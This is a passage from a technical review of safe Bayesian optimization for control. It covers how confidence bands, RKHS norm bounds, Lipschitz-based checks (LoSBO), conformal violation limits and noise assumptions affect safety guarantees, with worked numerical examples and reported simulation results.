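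Violations caused by a wrong confidence band are strongly dependent on one another. The band holds or fails as a whole, and when it fails, the 2021 theorem of Fiedler and colleagues does not limit the number of inputs at which the true function lies outside it. Suppose a few readings near the edge of the safe set are much too high by chance. They raise the GP's mean over a neighbourhood roughly a length-scale wide, and every setting in it may pass the safety check. SafeOpt tends to choose its next trials near the edge, and its basic form never lowers a lower bound, so settings certified as safe stay certified even after bad results.

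Two methods can both average one violation per 100-trial run but distribute the violations differently. If the first has δ = 0.01 for the whole run, at least 99% of its runs have no violation, but the remaining 1% may have up to 100 each. If the second has an independent risk of 0.01 in every trial, 63% of its runs have at least one violation. Sharing a model can similarly concentrate failures in a fleet. If 1,000 drones learn separately, δ = 0.01 allows about 10 failed confidence bands, but if they all use one model, it allows a 1% chance that the band is wrong for all of them at once.

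*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) limits the number of violations directly. The user sets the fraction of trials that may be unsafe and the probability δ with which that fraction may be exceeded. A fraction of 0.1 over 50 trials permits five violations. The algorithm widens the band after unsafe trials and returns to the seeds if there have been too many. This limit does not require a norm bound on the safety function, but the user has to accept some violations from the start.

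### How severe a violation can be

Neither δ nor ε depends on how much harm a violation causes. A drone that drifts a centimetre over a boundary and one that flies into a crowd each count as one violation.

A trajectory constraint can make violations worse. Once the state has left the safe region, the trajectory counts as unsafe whatever happens next, so the constraint no longer keeps a policy that minimizes cost away from danger. In a vehicle simulation by Schmid and colleagues, two policies both kept 90% of trajectories safe, but the optimal one, after entering the forbidden area, continued through it whenever that lowered the cost. The other policy, which was penalized for every unsafe step, left as fast as it could. Schmid and colleagues call the behaviour of such optimal policies "controversial" for many applications.

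One response is to constrain the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at the 99% level is the average cost of the worst 1% of runs. Suppose two drones each cross a boundary in 1% of flights, one by 0.1 metres and the other by 5 metres. Their violation rates are the same, but if the cost is the distance beyond the boundary in metres, their CVaRs at this level are 0.1 and 5. A limit of 0.5 would exclude the second drone.

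A CVaR limit also restricts the probability of a violation. If the average cost of the worst 1% of runs is within a limit, at most 1% of runs can exceed that limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CVaR as a tractable and conservative substitute for limiting that probability directly. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists uses in robot path planning and in healthcare, where the aim is to limit rare but severe adverse events. According to *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), two earlier methods that constrained CVaR had fewer violations than methods that constrained the expected cost.

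The protection CVaR gives depends on its level. For a normally distributed cost, the average of the worst 1% is 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the average of the worst half is only 0.8 above it. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) used the worst half of all runs, a level of 0.5, in its experiments. CVaR is also an average, so if the worst 1% of flights overshoot by 1 metre on average, one flight in 10,000 could still overshoot by 100 metres.

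### Bounds, observed rates and testing

All these figures are upper limits. Real failure rates are probably far lower in most cases, because a bound has to cover every case that its assumptions allow. Cosner and colleagues bound the risk over a whole trajectory using only the largest possible loss of safety in one step and the variance of the disturbances. Suppose that a robot starts 10 metres from an obstacle and on average gets no closer, that a disturbance never moves it more than 1 metre closer in a step, and that the standard deviation is at most 0.3 metres. Their bound on the probability of a collision within 100 steps is 1.5%, but if the disturbances are roughly normal, the true probability is below 0.1%. (A worst-case analysis would have to assume a collision after ten steps.) Similarly, Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the mean and standard deviation of a cost, requires a margin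 of almost 10 standard deviations to guarantee a risk of at most 1%, whereas 2.3 are enough if the cost is normally distributed.

The same gap appears in experiments with GP methods. Goodall's bounds guaranteed safety probabilities of 0.90 to 0.99, and the shielded policies had some violations early in training but none at the end. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws many possible dynamics functions from a GP and needs at least one of them to be close to the true dynamics everywhere. If a single draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being close enough, it takes about 4.6 million draws to be 99% confident that at least one is. The paper reports that its proof can require a large number of draws, but that far fewer were enough in practice. A user who takes fewer than the proof requires loses the guarantee and has to rely on tests for evidence of safety.

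Confirming a low failure rate by testing takes many trials. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a violation show with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.0001 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a violation. At 30 seconds each, that is 250 hours of operation, and some regulated fields require much lower rates. If one violation occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 47,000.

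Goodall uses the same formula to argue against checking each action by simulation. Checking one action for a risk of 0.0001 at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 simulated trajectories. The paper gives this number for a risk of 0.00001, which would take about 460,000. Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical, but it measures the simulated system's failure rate, which may differ from the real system's.

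The trials must also be independent and test the same thing, which is difficult while the system is still learning. Each update changes the policy, so clean trials of the old policy are only indirect evidence about the new one. Because one wrong band can cause many violations, a test of δ has to count whole learning runs. If the quadrotor's 30 evaluations without a violation had been independent, they would show a violation rate below about 10%. But they belonged to one learning run, and a single clean run rules out only failure rates above 95%. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of learning runs contain a violation, an engineer would need about 300 complete runs without a violation, each started again with new data.

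## When the assumptions behind the band are wrong

If the norm bound B is too small, or the kernel does not suit the function, the band can miss the true function in most runs, however small δ is.

### What the norm bound asks of an engineer

The RKHS norm has a precise meaning. For a kernel such as the squared exponential, it adds up the frequencies that make up the function, with a weight that rises steeply with frequency, so fast ripples raise the norm far more than slow ones. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) examine this description and several others, but find none that converts realistic prior knowledge into a value for the norm. They know of no way to do so except in trivial cases.

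For example, suppose the safety function is a bump of height 1 and width w, f(x) = exp(−x²/2w²). Under the running example's kernel, which has length-scale 1, the function's norm is w/(2w² − 1)^(1/4).

| Width w | Steepest slope | RKHS norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.10 |
| 0.71 | 0.85 | 2.36 |
| 0.70 | 0.87 | infinite |

The last two bumps differ by at most about 0.01, which is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation in the example. An engineer would need hundreds of readings at the most informative setting to tell them apart. Yet B = 3 is valid for one, and no B is valid for the other. Looking only at a short range of settings does not help, because the functions in this space are so smooth that their values on any interval determine them everywhere.

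Real machines can behave much less smoothly than a bump. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its distance from the target by a at every step. With a = 0.9999, the distance shrinks almost to nothing over 100,000 steps, and with a = 1.0001 it grows 22,000-fold. Any score based on that distance therefore changes sharply at the edge of stability, which is often the limit the engineer wants to stay within. The norm over the whole range can then be enormous, even if the function changes slowly wherever the machine actually runs.

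Measurements do not determine B either. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, explain that finite data generally give only an underestimate, which is the norm of the smoothest function that passes through the readings. For example, an exact reading of 1 at x = 0 implies that the norm is at least 1. If an engineer set B to 1, only the function k(x, 0) would fit both the reading and the bound, so a single measurement would remove all uncertainty.

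Choosing a very large B to be safe can stop SafeOpt from exploring. After the first reading in the running example, β is 3.72 + B, so the lower bound at x = 0 is 0.62 − 0.0995B. The norm bound also implies only that the Lipschitz constant L is at most B. With L = B, SafeOpt cannot certify even the next candidate, 0.1 away, once B exceeds 3.1, and above 6.2 the band at the seed itself extends below the threshold. Fiedler and colleagues add that users cannot easily judge which values of B are conservative, because they have no sense of the norm's scale.

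### Fixed multipliers and wrong norms in simulation

Fixing β at 2, 3 or 4 implicitly assumes a bound on the function's norm. In the running example with λ = 0.01, the noise term of the computable formula is 3.72, so a β of 2 or 3 is too small for any function. A β of 4 leaves room for a norm of 0.28, but a function with that norm never exceeds 0.28, and the reading was 1. With λ = 0.15, β values of 2, 3 and 4 correspond to norm bounds of 1.13, 2.13 and 3.13 after one reading. Whether a β of 2 is large enough therefore depends on λ and on the function's norm, which nobody has stated. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) calls the guarantees of algorithms with a fixed β "mundane in practice".

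Fiedler and colleagues measured how often a band with β = 2 fails. They generated 100 functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with norm 10 under a squared exponential kernel with length-scale 0.14. For each function they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 readings, at random inputs between 0 and 1, with normal noise of variance 0.01. The GP used the correct kernel and length-scale. They checked on a fine grid whether the function stayed inside the band over the whole interval. On average, a function left the band in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

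That standard deviation is not far below about 4,450, the largest possible for counts between 0 and 10,000 with this average, so at least two thirds of the functions had a failure rate below 20% or above 80%. Whether β = 2 was adequate therefore depended mostly on the function, which a user does not know.

Some of the failures probably lay outside the range of the data. Far from any reading, the band extends only 2 units above and below zero, but a function with norm 10 can reach 10. A safe algorithm might never run a trial there, so the function can leave the band without causing an unsafe trial.

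Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt itself on 100 functions with norm 10 to count unsafe trials. They set each safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, which made part of the range unsafe. They gave the algorithm a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope and ran it 10,000 times per function, with fresh noise each time. The table gives the share of runs with at least one unsafe trial and the share in which the algorithm never started exploring. "Final performance" is how far the chosen setting's value lay above the threshold, as a percentage of the best possible.

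| SafeOpt with | Unsafe runs, worst function | Unsafe runs, average | Did not start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 28.62% | 3.95% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| Computable β, B = 2.5 | 13.38% | 0.86% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| Computable β, B = 10 (true norm) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| Computable β, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.7% |

On the worst function, β = 2 led to unsafe trials in 2,862 of 10,000 runs, while the rigorous β with the true norm led to none. With the norm wrongly set to 2.5, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although δ = 0.01 should allow only about 100. The theorem's 1% limit applies to every function that meets its assumptions, so the wrong norm's average of 0.86% over a hundred functions does not show that the limit was met. The rate for each function matters because an engineer with one machine has only one function.

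The table also shows why engineers are tempted to use small multipliers. With B set to the true norm, almost a third of the runs never started, and doubling B raised this to two thirds. The rigorous version was also far more cautious than δ = 0.01 requires, with no unsafe run in a million.

These were synthetic functions of a single variable, drawn from the kernel's own function space, and the simulation supplied an exact norm and a valid Lipschitz constant. The results show that a fixed β or a wrong norm can cause violations even when the other assumptions hold. They do not show how often this happens on hardware, where several teams have used fixed multipliers successfully. Both the hardware successes and the simulated failures fit Fiedler and colleagues' conclusion that SafeOpt, as engineers have used it, behaves "cautiously" but does not enforce hard safety limits.

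### Length-scales fitted to few readings

The norm depends on the kernel, so an engineer cannot choose B without also choosing the length-scale. The bump of width 0.70 has an infinite norm when the length-scale is 1, but a norm of 1 when the length-scale is 0.70.

Evidence maximization, the usual way to set the length-scale, can go badly wrong when data are few. Suppose the second trial in the running example, at x = 0.5, gives a reading of 0.9. The two readings are nearly equal, so the evidence is highest for a function that does not vary, and the procedure picks the longest length-scale the software allows. In the limit, the GP treats the function as constant. Its mean at x = 3 is then 0.95 and its standard deviation 0.07, so with β = 2 the lower end of the band is 0.80. With a length-scale of 1 it would be −1.98.

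Two readings half a unit apart provide almost no information about x = 3. They are only 2.8 times as probable under an infinite length-scale as under a length-scale of 1, which is weak evidence for certifying the entire range. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2022) describes the general problem. With few data, the marginal likelihood often falls only slowly on either side of its peak. Much shorter length-scales therefore remain plausible, but the fitted GP doesn't account for them. Safe exploration seems especially prone to this problem because it starts with readings close together around a setting that already works.

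Fiedler and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong length-scale while using the rigorous β and the true norm. They used Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions than the squared exponential. When the GP's length-scale was four times too long, 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function had a violation. They also report a rate of 12.57% over all runs, which cannot be right if the worst function's rate was 9.43%. Even the lower figure is about nine times the permitted 1%.

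A length-scale five times too short mainly made the algorithm find worse settings. When the functions came from a Matérn kernel, using a squared exponential kernel with the right length-scale made almost no visible difference. The theorem no longer applied, however, because such functions generally lie outside the squared exponential kernel's function space. In these tests, the length-scale mattered more than the type of kernel.

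Capone and colleagues widen the band to allow for length-scales that the data have not ruled out. Their method has three steps.

1. Choose a prior distribution for the length-scales and update it with the data by Bayes' rule.
2. Find a lower and an upper length-scale that enclose most of the resulting probability, such as 95%.
3. Centre the band on the mean of the fitted GP, but take the standard deviation from a GP with the lower length-scale, which is more uncertain away from the data. Then increase the multiplier to cover the differences between the models in the range.

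With one input, the multiplier grows to √(ℓ″/ℓ′) · (b + 2‖y‖/σₙ), where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the lower and upper length-scales, b is the largest multiplier needed for any single length-scale between them, and ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared readings. If the range in the running example is 0.5 to 2 and b is 2, the two readings give a multiplier of 58, which makes the band too wide to certify anything as safe.

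Capone and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical factor becomes very large, so their experiments set β to 2 and keep only the more cautious standard deviation. In their notation, the multiplier is the square root of β, or about 1.4. The experiments therefore test the idea behind the theorem but not its guarantee. The table shows how many held-out measurements fell outside the band.

| Data set | Training points | Ordinary GP | Widened band |
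|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcos robot arm | 850 | 98% | 8% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 10,000 | 97% | 1% |
| Boston house prices | 50 | 41% | 19% |
| Boston house prices | 450 | 48% | 35% |
| Wine quality | 200 | 4% | 1% |

If predictions were normally distributed and the model were exactly right, a band of 1.4 standard deviations would miss about 16% of the points. Noise in the measured values may account for some of the misses. Even so, the ordinary GP was grossly overconfident on the robot arm, and giving it more than ten times as much data hardly helped. The widened band corrected this, but it still missed more points than it should on the house prices.

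In simulations, Capone and colleagues had a one-joint arm follow a target using a model trained on only ten data points. Controllers based on the widened band achieved the required tracking accuracy, while those based on the ordinary GP did not.

The method assumes that the function is a random draw from a GP and that the user can state a prior for the length-scales. Capone and colleagues found no direct counterpart for a fixed function with a bounded norm. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, documents that many practitioners set the kernel's parameters by hand instead of fitting them, but adds that it is not always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

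### Estimating the norm from data

B is hard to derive, so several methods try to estimate it during the run. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates thousands of random functions that agree with the readings so far, allowing for noise. Each function is a finite weighted sum of kernels, so the computer can calculate its norm exactly. The algorithm averages these norms and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random draws is likely to be from its expected value. It then requires B to be at least this total. A neural network trained on artificial functions supplies the first guess of B. In an example with a true norm of 1, the total fell from 5.71 after 5 readings to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

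The method no longer needs a known B, but it assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true one. The user influences this by choosing how large the random weights may be. In one test, Tokmak and colleagues deliberately set this limit too low. PACSBO still made no unsafe trial, but SafeOpt did when its norm bound was also too low. With a limit this low, however, PACSBO's safety can depend on the neural network's guess, and the probability statement then means little. Tokmak and colleagues also note that some functions can be constructed to violate their assumption, and they leave a proof of safety to later work.

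Tokmak and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee under a different assumption, that the true function's norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The true norm is then unlikely to be larger than nearly all the others. The algorithm generates 1,000 random functions, discards the just under 80 with the largest norms, and sets B to the largest remaining norm or a neural network's guess, whichever is higher. With 99% confidence over the random draw of the 1,000 functions, B is large enough with probability at least 90%.

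Combining the 90% with δ = 0.01 for the noise gives a guarantee of 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%. So even if the new assumption is true, the method allows a violation in roughly 11% of runs. The algorithm also keeps the smallest estimate from all rounds so far, which favours estimates that happen to be too low. Tokmak and colleagues argue that the 90% still covers all rounds together, though a plain union bound over the 30 rounds of their hardware experiment would give no guarantee.

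The test results were better than the guarantee. On 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated the norm only twice. This test was favourable because the artificial functions were built in the same way as the algorithm's own random functions, as sums of kernels with random weights and centres. On a function with norm 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials with B = 1 and missed the best setting with B = 25, while the new method found the best setting without any unsafe trials. The new method also made no unsafe trials in six simulated control tasks or while tuning a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright by swinging a horizontal arm.

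Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the new assumption makes their method essentially Bayesian. Nobody can sample from the process that produced a particular machine, so the random functions act as a prior. The user no longer has to guess a norm, but has to trust that the machine's safety function resembles these random functions. Data can make the resulting B more realistic, but the guarantee no longer covers every fixed function in the space.

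Later work has not removed this difficulty for safe exploration. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* that existing estimators for norms and Lipschitz constants are either heuristic or have guarantees that hold only on average over random functions. Their own method needs neither a norm nor a Lipschitz constant, but its guarantee depends on a model chosen by the user. The method draws complete functions, which may include jumps, from this model, and the band runs from the lowest to the highest of them at each setting.

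Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm of a fixed function on a firm theoretical basis. They measure the function on finer and finer grids, calculate the norm of the smoothest function through each set of readings, and extrapolate the rising sequence of norms to its limit. The method needs exact readings, safe access to the whole input range, and a function somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, and it does not cover the squared exponential kernel. A control law that a computer can evaluate offline suits these conditions, but a robot that must find out which settings are safe cannot measure all of them first.

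### Taking the Gaussian process out of the safety check

Fiedler and colleagues propose a more radical repair, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It keeps the GP for choosing which safe setting to try next, but the GP has no part in deciding what is safe. The safety check uses only a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error. After a reading y at setting x, LoSBO adds to the safe set every setting x′ that satisfies

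y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h

where h is the safety threshold, as before.

The proof follows SafeOpt's, with y − E in place of the lower end of the band. The reading exceeds the true value by at most E, so f(x) ≥ y − E, and therefore

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h

and x′ is safe. If the seeds are safe, LoSBO therefore never runs an unsafe setting. The proof involves no kernel, norm bound, β or δ. If L and E are valid, safety is certain, whereas SafeOpt offers it only with high probability and Zhang and colleagues' conformal method permits some violations.

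In the running example, with L = 1 and E = 0.3, the setting x = 0.5 passes because 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. LoSBO certifies everything within 0.7 of the seed, compared with 0.52 for SafeOpt with β = 4.72. The comparison favours LoSBO somewhat, because E is three standard deviations of the example's noise, and normally distributed noise can exceed any limit. A wrong L is as dangerous as a wrong B. If the true function were f(x) = 1 − 2|x|, the setting x = 0.7 would pass the check with L = 1, although its true value would be −0.4.

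A larger E can also prevent false alarms. If a certified setting's true value is just above the threshold of 0, the setting is safe, but a measurement error of −0.3 would make it look like a violation and might trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues therefore suggest setting E to twice the noise limit. Every newly certified setting then has a true value at least 0.3 above the threshold, so no reading there can fall below it. In the example, this shrinks the certified range from 0.7 to 0.4 on each side, which excludes x = 0.5.

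Because the two roles are separate, a poor GP can waste trials but cannot cause a violation. An engineer can therefore refit the length-scale or change β during a run. Fiedler and colleagues ran LoSBO on the same kind of functions with β = 2, the multiplier that had caused violations in SafeOpt. No run was unsafe, as the theorem requires, and only 0.02% of runs did not start. Final performance was 90.9%, compared with 82.5% for SafeOpt with the true norm. But the simulation calculated L from the function itself and added 10%, which no user of a real machine can do.

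LoSBO has no proof that it will find a good setting. SafeOpt's proof of near-optimality does not carry over because it needs the GP's band to determine the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some contrived cases, although they encountered none. For instance, if the GP's band is too low near the edge of the safe set, the algorithm may find nothing worth trying there and stop expanding the set. This failure is much better than an unsafe trial, and the engineer can respond by increasing β.

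Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a grid of candidates, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, avoids the grid by using the balls that make up the safe set. Each sufficiently high reading y certifies a ball around its setting, with radius (y − E − h)/L. The algorithm searches these balls for the point where the GP's mean plus β standard deviations is highest. Fiedler and colleagues tested it on functions with up to ten inputs.

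LoSBO's practical value depends on whether engineers can justify L more easily than B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulations. L has understandable units, such as centimetres of clearance lost per unit of controller gain, and is less sensitive than B to details that no measurement could reveal. The two narrowest bumps in the earlier table have steepest slopes of 0.85 and 0.87, but their norms are 2.36 and infinity.

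Tokmak and colleagues (2025), however, consider a Lipschitz constant similarly hard to estimate, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* calls finding an upper bound "not trivial". Estimating L on the machine would require trials that are already known to be safe. The edge of stability is a problem for L as well as for B, because a tiny parameter change there can make performance collapse. An L large enough to cover the collapse lets the safe set grow only in tiny steps, while a smaller one may allow settings beyond the edge to be certified as safe. An engineer who can justify a slope limit right up to that edge has good reason to prefer LoSBO, but a slope observed only in the middle of the range is not enough.

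## What observation noise does to the guarantee

Every safety check described so far needs an engineer to supply a figure for the measurement error, such as the noise scale R in SafeOpt's band or the error limit E in LoSBO. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) lists the noise assumption, the kernel and the norm bound among the conditions that the high-probability safety claim depends on in practice. The damage from a wrong figure depends partly on where the noise enters.

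### Three entry points

In parameter tuning, noise affects the measured safety value. A sensor might record a drone's smallest distance from an obstacle as 12 centimetres when it was really 8. The error can lead the algorithm to certify unsafe neighbouring settings as safe, though it doesn't change what happened on that run.

When a method learns dynamics, the recorded next state can also be noisy. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* assumes that this record has sub-Gaussian error, while the state and control input before the step are known exactly. This assumption is hard to meet with a single sensor, because the next state in one record is the starting state in the following one. The method must also separate recording errors from real disturbances. If it treats gusts of wind as sensor error, it may predict the average motion well, but the drone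 will stray further from the prediction than the band allows.

Noise can also enter the state estimate the agent acts on. If a drone is 0.4 metres from a wall but its sensor reads 0.6, it may choose an action that is safe at 0.6 metres but causes a collision at 0.4, even if its dynamics model is perfect. The same errors corrupt the GP's inputs, which standard GP regression treats as exact.

### Noise described correctly and noise understated

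Suppose the true noise variance in the running example is 0.25 (a standard deviation of 0.5), and the single reading at x = 0 is still 1. The table shows the GP's predictions at x = 0.5 under the wrong variance and the right one.

| Noise variance given to the GP | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (understated) | 0.874 | 0.478 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 (correct) | 0.706 | 0.614 | −0.21 |

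The setting passes the check with the understated variance but fails with the correct one. If the function is a draw from the GP prior, x = 0.5 is unsafe with probability 12.5%, but the understated variance gives 3.4%.

Even a rigorously derived multiplier β doesn't ensure the stated coverage if R is set too low. With B = 1, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, β is 4.72 and the band at x = 0 extends 0.47 to either side of the mean. If the true function is k(x, 0) and the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.5, f(0) falls outside this band about one time in three.

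When the engineer describes the noise correctly, the guarantee still holds, but it takes more readings to show that a point is safe. With R = 0.5 and λ = 0.25, the band at x = 0 extends down to −1.12 after the first reading, and it takes six readings averaging 1 to bring its lower end above 0. After 25 such readings, the band is exactly as narrow as it would be after one reading with variance 0.01. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, note that their bands also stay valid, though wider, when the user enters an upper limit on the noise instead of its exact size. An engineer who is unsure how large the noise is should therefore overstate it.

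Repeating a seed setting, which is safe by assumption, can give an estimate of the noise scale. Five readings are too few, because even if the noise is normal, its true standard deviation could be 2.4 times the sample value at 95% confidence. With 30 readings, that factor falls to 1.3. The estimate also applies only to the seed, and the noise may be larger elsewhere.

### Limiting the violation rate instead

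Zhang and colleagues' conformal method, which limits the fraction of unsafe trials, does not require the GP to be right. Online conformal prediction adjusts the width of an uncertainty interval according to how often earlier intervals have failed. The method selects trials as SafeOpt does, but it recalculates β after each one from a running score Δ:

Δ ← Δ + η(e − a)

Here e is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η is an update rate, and a is an internal target below the allowed fraction α. The algorithm sets β so that a normal variable lies within β standard deviations of its mean with probability Δ. For example, Δ = 0.95 gives β = 1.96. If Δ reaches 1, β is infinite and only the seeds remain in the safe set.

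This limits the number of violations. Just before the last unsafe trial in a run of T trials, Δ must have been below 1, since otherwise the algorithm would have run a seed. If Δ started at Δ₁, fewer than (1 − Δ₁)/η + a(T − 1) earlier trials were therefore unsafe. Zhang and colleagues choose a so that this bound, plus one for the last unsafe trial, equals αT. The argument does not depend on the kernel, the norm bound or the shape of the safety function.

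For example, with T = 25, α = 0.1, η = 2 and Δ₁ = 0, a is 0.042. If the first trial is unsafe, Δ rises to 1.92 and the next 12 trials use seeds. The run can contain at most two unsafe trials.

The method can easily incur the violations it permits. While Δ is 0 or less, β is 0, so the algorithm compares only the GP's mean with the threshold. In the running example it would certify even x = 3, where the reading has no practical effect. The guarantee also requires an allowance of at least one violation. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for any α above 0, but with α = 0.01 and 50 trials, a single unsafe trial exceeds the limit, and the algorithm does not rule out an unsafe first trial.

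Noise can push an unsafe trial's reading above the safety threshold of 0. The version of the algorithm for noisy readings therefore counts a trial as unsafe whenever its reading falls below a higher back-off level, ω. Over T trials, it sets ω so that the noise exceeds it with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T) in any one trial. If the errors are independent, the algorithm then counts all the unsafe trials with probability at least 1 − δ. For 25 trials and δ = 0.1, the limit per trial is 0.42%, so with normal noise ω is 2.6 standard deviations of the noise.

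The noise can have any distribution, but the user needs an upper bound on its tail. Zhang and colleagues show how to estimate this bound from noise samples. Their formula requires at least 130,000 samples to reach 0.42% with 99% confidence. A sensor on a test bench could supply these in minutes, but collecting them would take over 1,000 hours if each sample required a 30-second run of the machine.

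Zhang and colleagues compared the conformal method with SafeOpt on an artificial safety function with a known norm, giving the GP either the correct length-scale of 0.9 or a wrong one of 2.7. Without noise, SafeOpt had no violations when the length-scale was correct and the norm bound was valid, but with the wrong length-scale, more than 30% of its trials were unsafe for a substantial part of a 50-trial run. The conformal method stayed within its 30% allowance throughout. It also reached 97.5% of the best possible value, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt.

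Zhang and colleagues then added Gaussian noise and set SafeOpt's norm bound to ten times the true norm. With the correct length-scale, both methods met their targets. With the wrong length-scale, the conformal method still met its target, but SafeOpt did so only when the noise variance was 0.1 or more. They explain that larger noise makes SafeOpt more conservative about which settings it treats as safe.

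The published settings made SafeOpt extremely pessimistic. Its norm bound was 16.9, and with a noise variance of 0.1, even 25 readings at the seed would leave the band there extending at least 1.26 below the mean, while the seed's true value was only 0.946. SafeOpt could hardly have certified anything beyond its seed. The length-scale was as wrong as before, but the algorithm never explored far enough for this to matter. An absence of violations under heavy noise is therefore weak evidence that the model is right, and a better sensor could expose the error.

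### Constraints that nobody can measure

Some safety constraints depend on a quantity that no sensor can measure. A drug trial may require that patients do no worse than they would have under the standard treatment, but nobody can observe that outcome for a patient who received the new drug, however many times the trial is repeated.

Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, replace the missing outcome with a cautious estimate and then apply the conformal method. The procedure below is for an outcome where higher is better and an estimate that may be too low 1% of the time.

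1. Train a predictor on part of the existing data from the standard treatment.
2. On the rest of the data, record how far each true outcome exceeds its prediction.
3. Add the 99th percentile of these excesses to the prediction for each new patient. (This takes at least 99 patients in step 2, since otherwise the estimate is infinite.)
4. Count a violation if the new treatment's outcome is below this estimate by more than a chosen tolerance.

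A violation can go uncounted when the estimate is too low, so the method lowers its target violation rate to allow for this risk. If at most 5% of trials may be unsafe and 1% of estimates may be too low, the conformal algorithm has to aim for a violation rate of (0.05 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 4%. With four estimated quantities, each with a 1% risk, the target falls to about 1%.

Avery and colleagues tested the method on a chemical reaction simulator, which can calculate the outcome that can't be observed in a real experiment. The rate of counted violations stayed below the limit, and only a few of them were real. Bayesian optimization without a safety constraint far exceeded the limit. With a small tolerance, the algorithm was so cautious that it often went back to the standard treatment.

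The estimate is valid only if the earlier patients resemble the new ones, or if the user weights the data correctly for the differences. Avery and colleagues give the example of using data from one hospital for a trial at another that serves an older population. If the population changes during the trial, their method gives the standard treatment at every other step to keep the comparison data current. They also warn that limiting the violation rate is not enough by itself in medicine and most other high-risk fields; a 5% limit allows 50 unsafe treatments among 1,000 patients.

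### Uneven noise and heavy tails

A standard GP uses one noise variance everywhere, but real noise is often heteroscedastic, meaning that its variance depends on the input. *tidyHEBO* (2026), which presents an optimizer for scientific experiments, notes that measurement variance may change across the range of settings or grow with the measured value, and that a standard GP may then misstate its uncertainty. Suppose half of an engineer's readings come from settings where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and half from settings where it is 0.7. The average variance is 0.25, so a single fitted standard deviation would be 0.5, which is too large for the quiet settings and too small for the noisy ones.

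*Gaussian Processes with State-Dependent Noise for Stochastic Control* (2023) presents a method that learns the noise variance as a function of the state, together with the system's behaviour. This helps where there are data, but safe exploration requires judging settings that have never been tried. The sub-Gaussian guarantee still holds when the noise varies between settings, as long as R is large enough for the noisiest setting the algorithm might run. In this example R = 0.7 would be large enough, but it would slow learning in the quiet region.

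No value of R is large enough if the noise has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, for example, looks much like a normal distribution near its centre, but it makes an error of more than five standard deviations about 400 times as likely.

Teutsch and colleagues derive bands for several types of noise and show how much wider the bands must be when the assumption about the noise is weaker. The table gives the number of noise standard deviations a band must allow to keep the failure probability at 0.001, either at one input or, using the union bound, at 1,000 inputs together.

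| Assumption about the noise | One input | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or lighter tails | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Only the variance is known | 31.6 | 1,000 |

The bands were tested in a simulated control problem with skewed noise that is not sub-Gaussian. For each of 1,000 test states, the controller had to find an action it could certify as safe. With a band designed for noise whose tails fall off exponentially, it succeeded in 71.6% of the states after 1,000 data points. With the band that used only the variance, it never succeeded, because the band was too wide. A very wide band avoids false certificates, but a controller that cannot certify any action needs another safe way to act.

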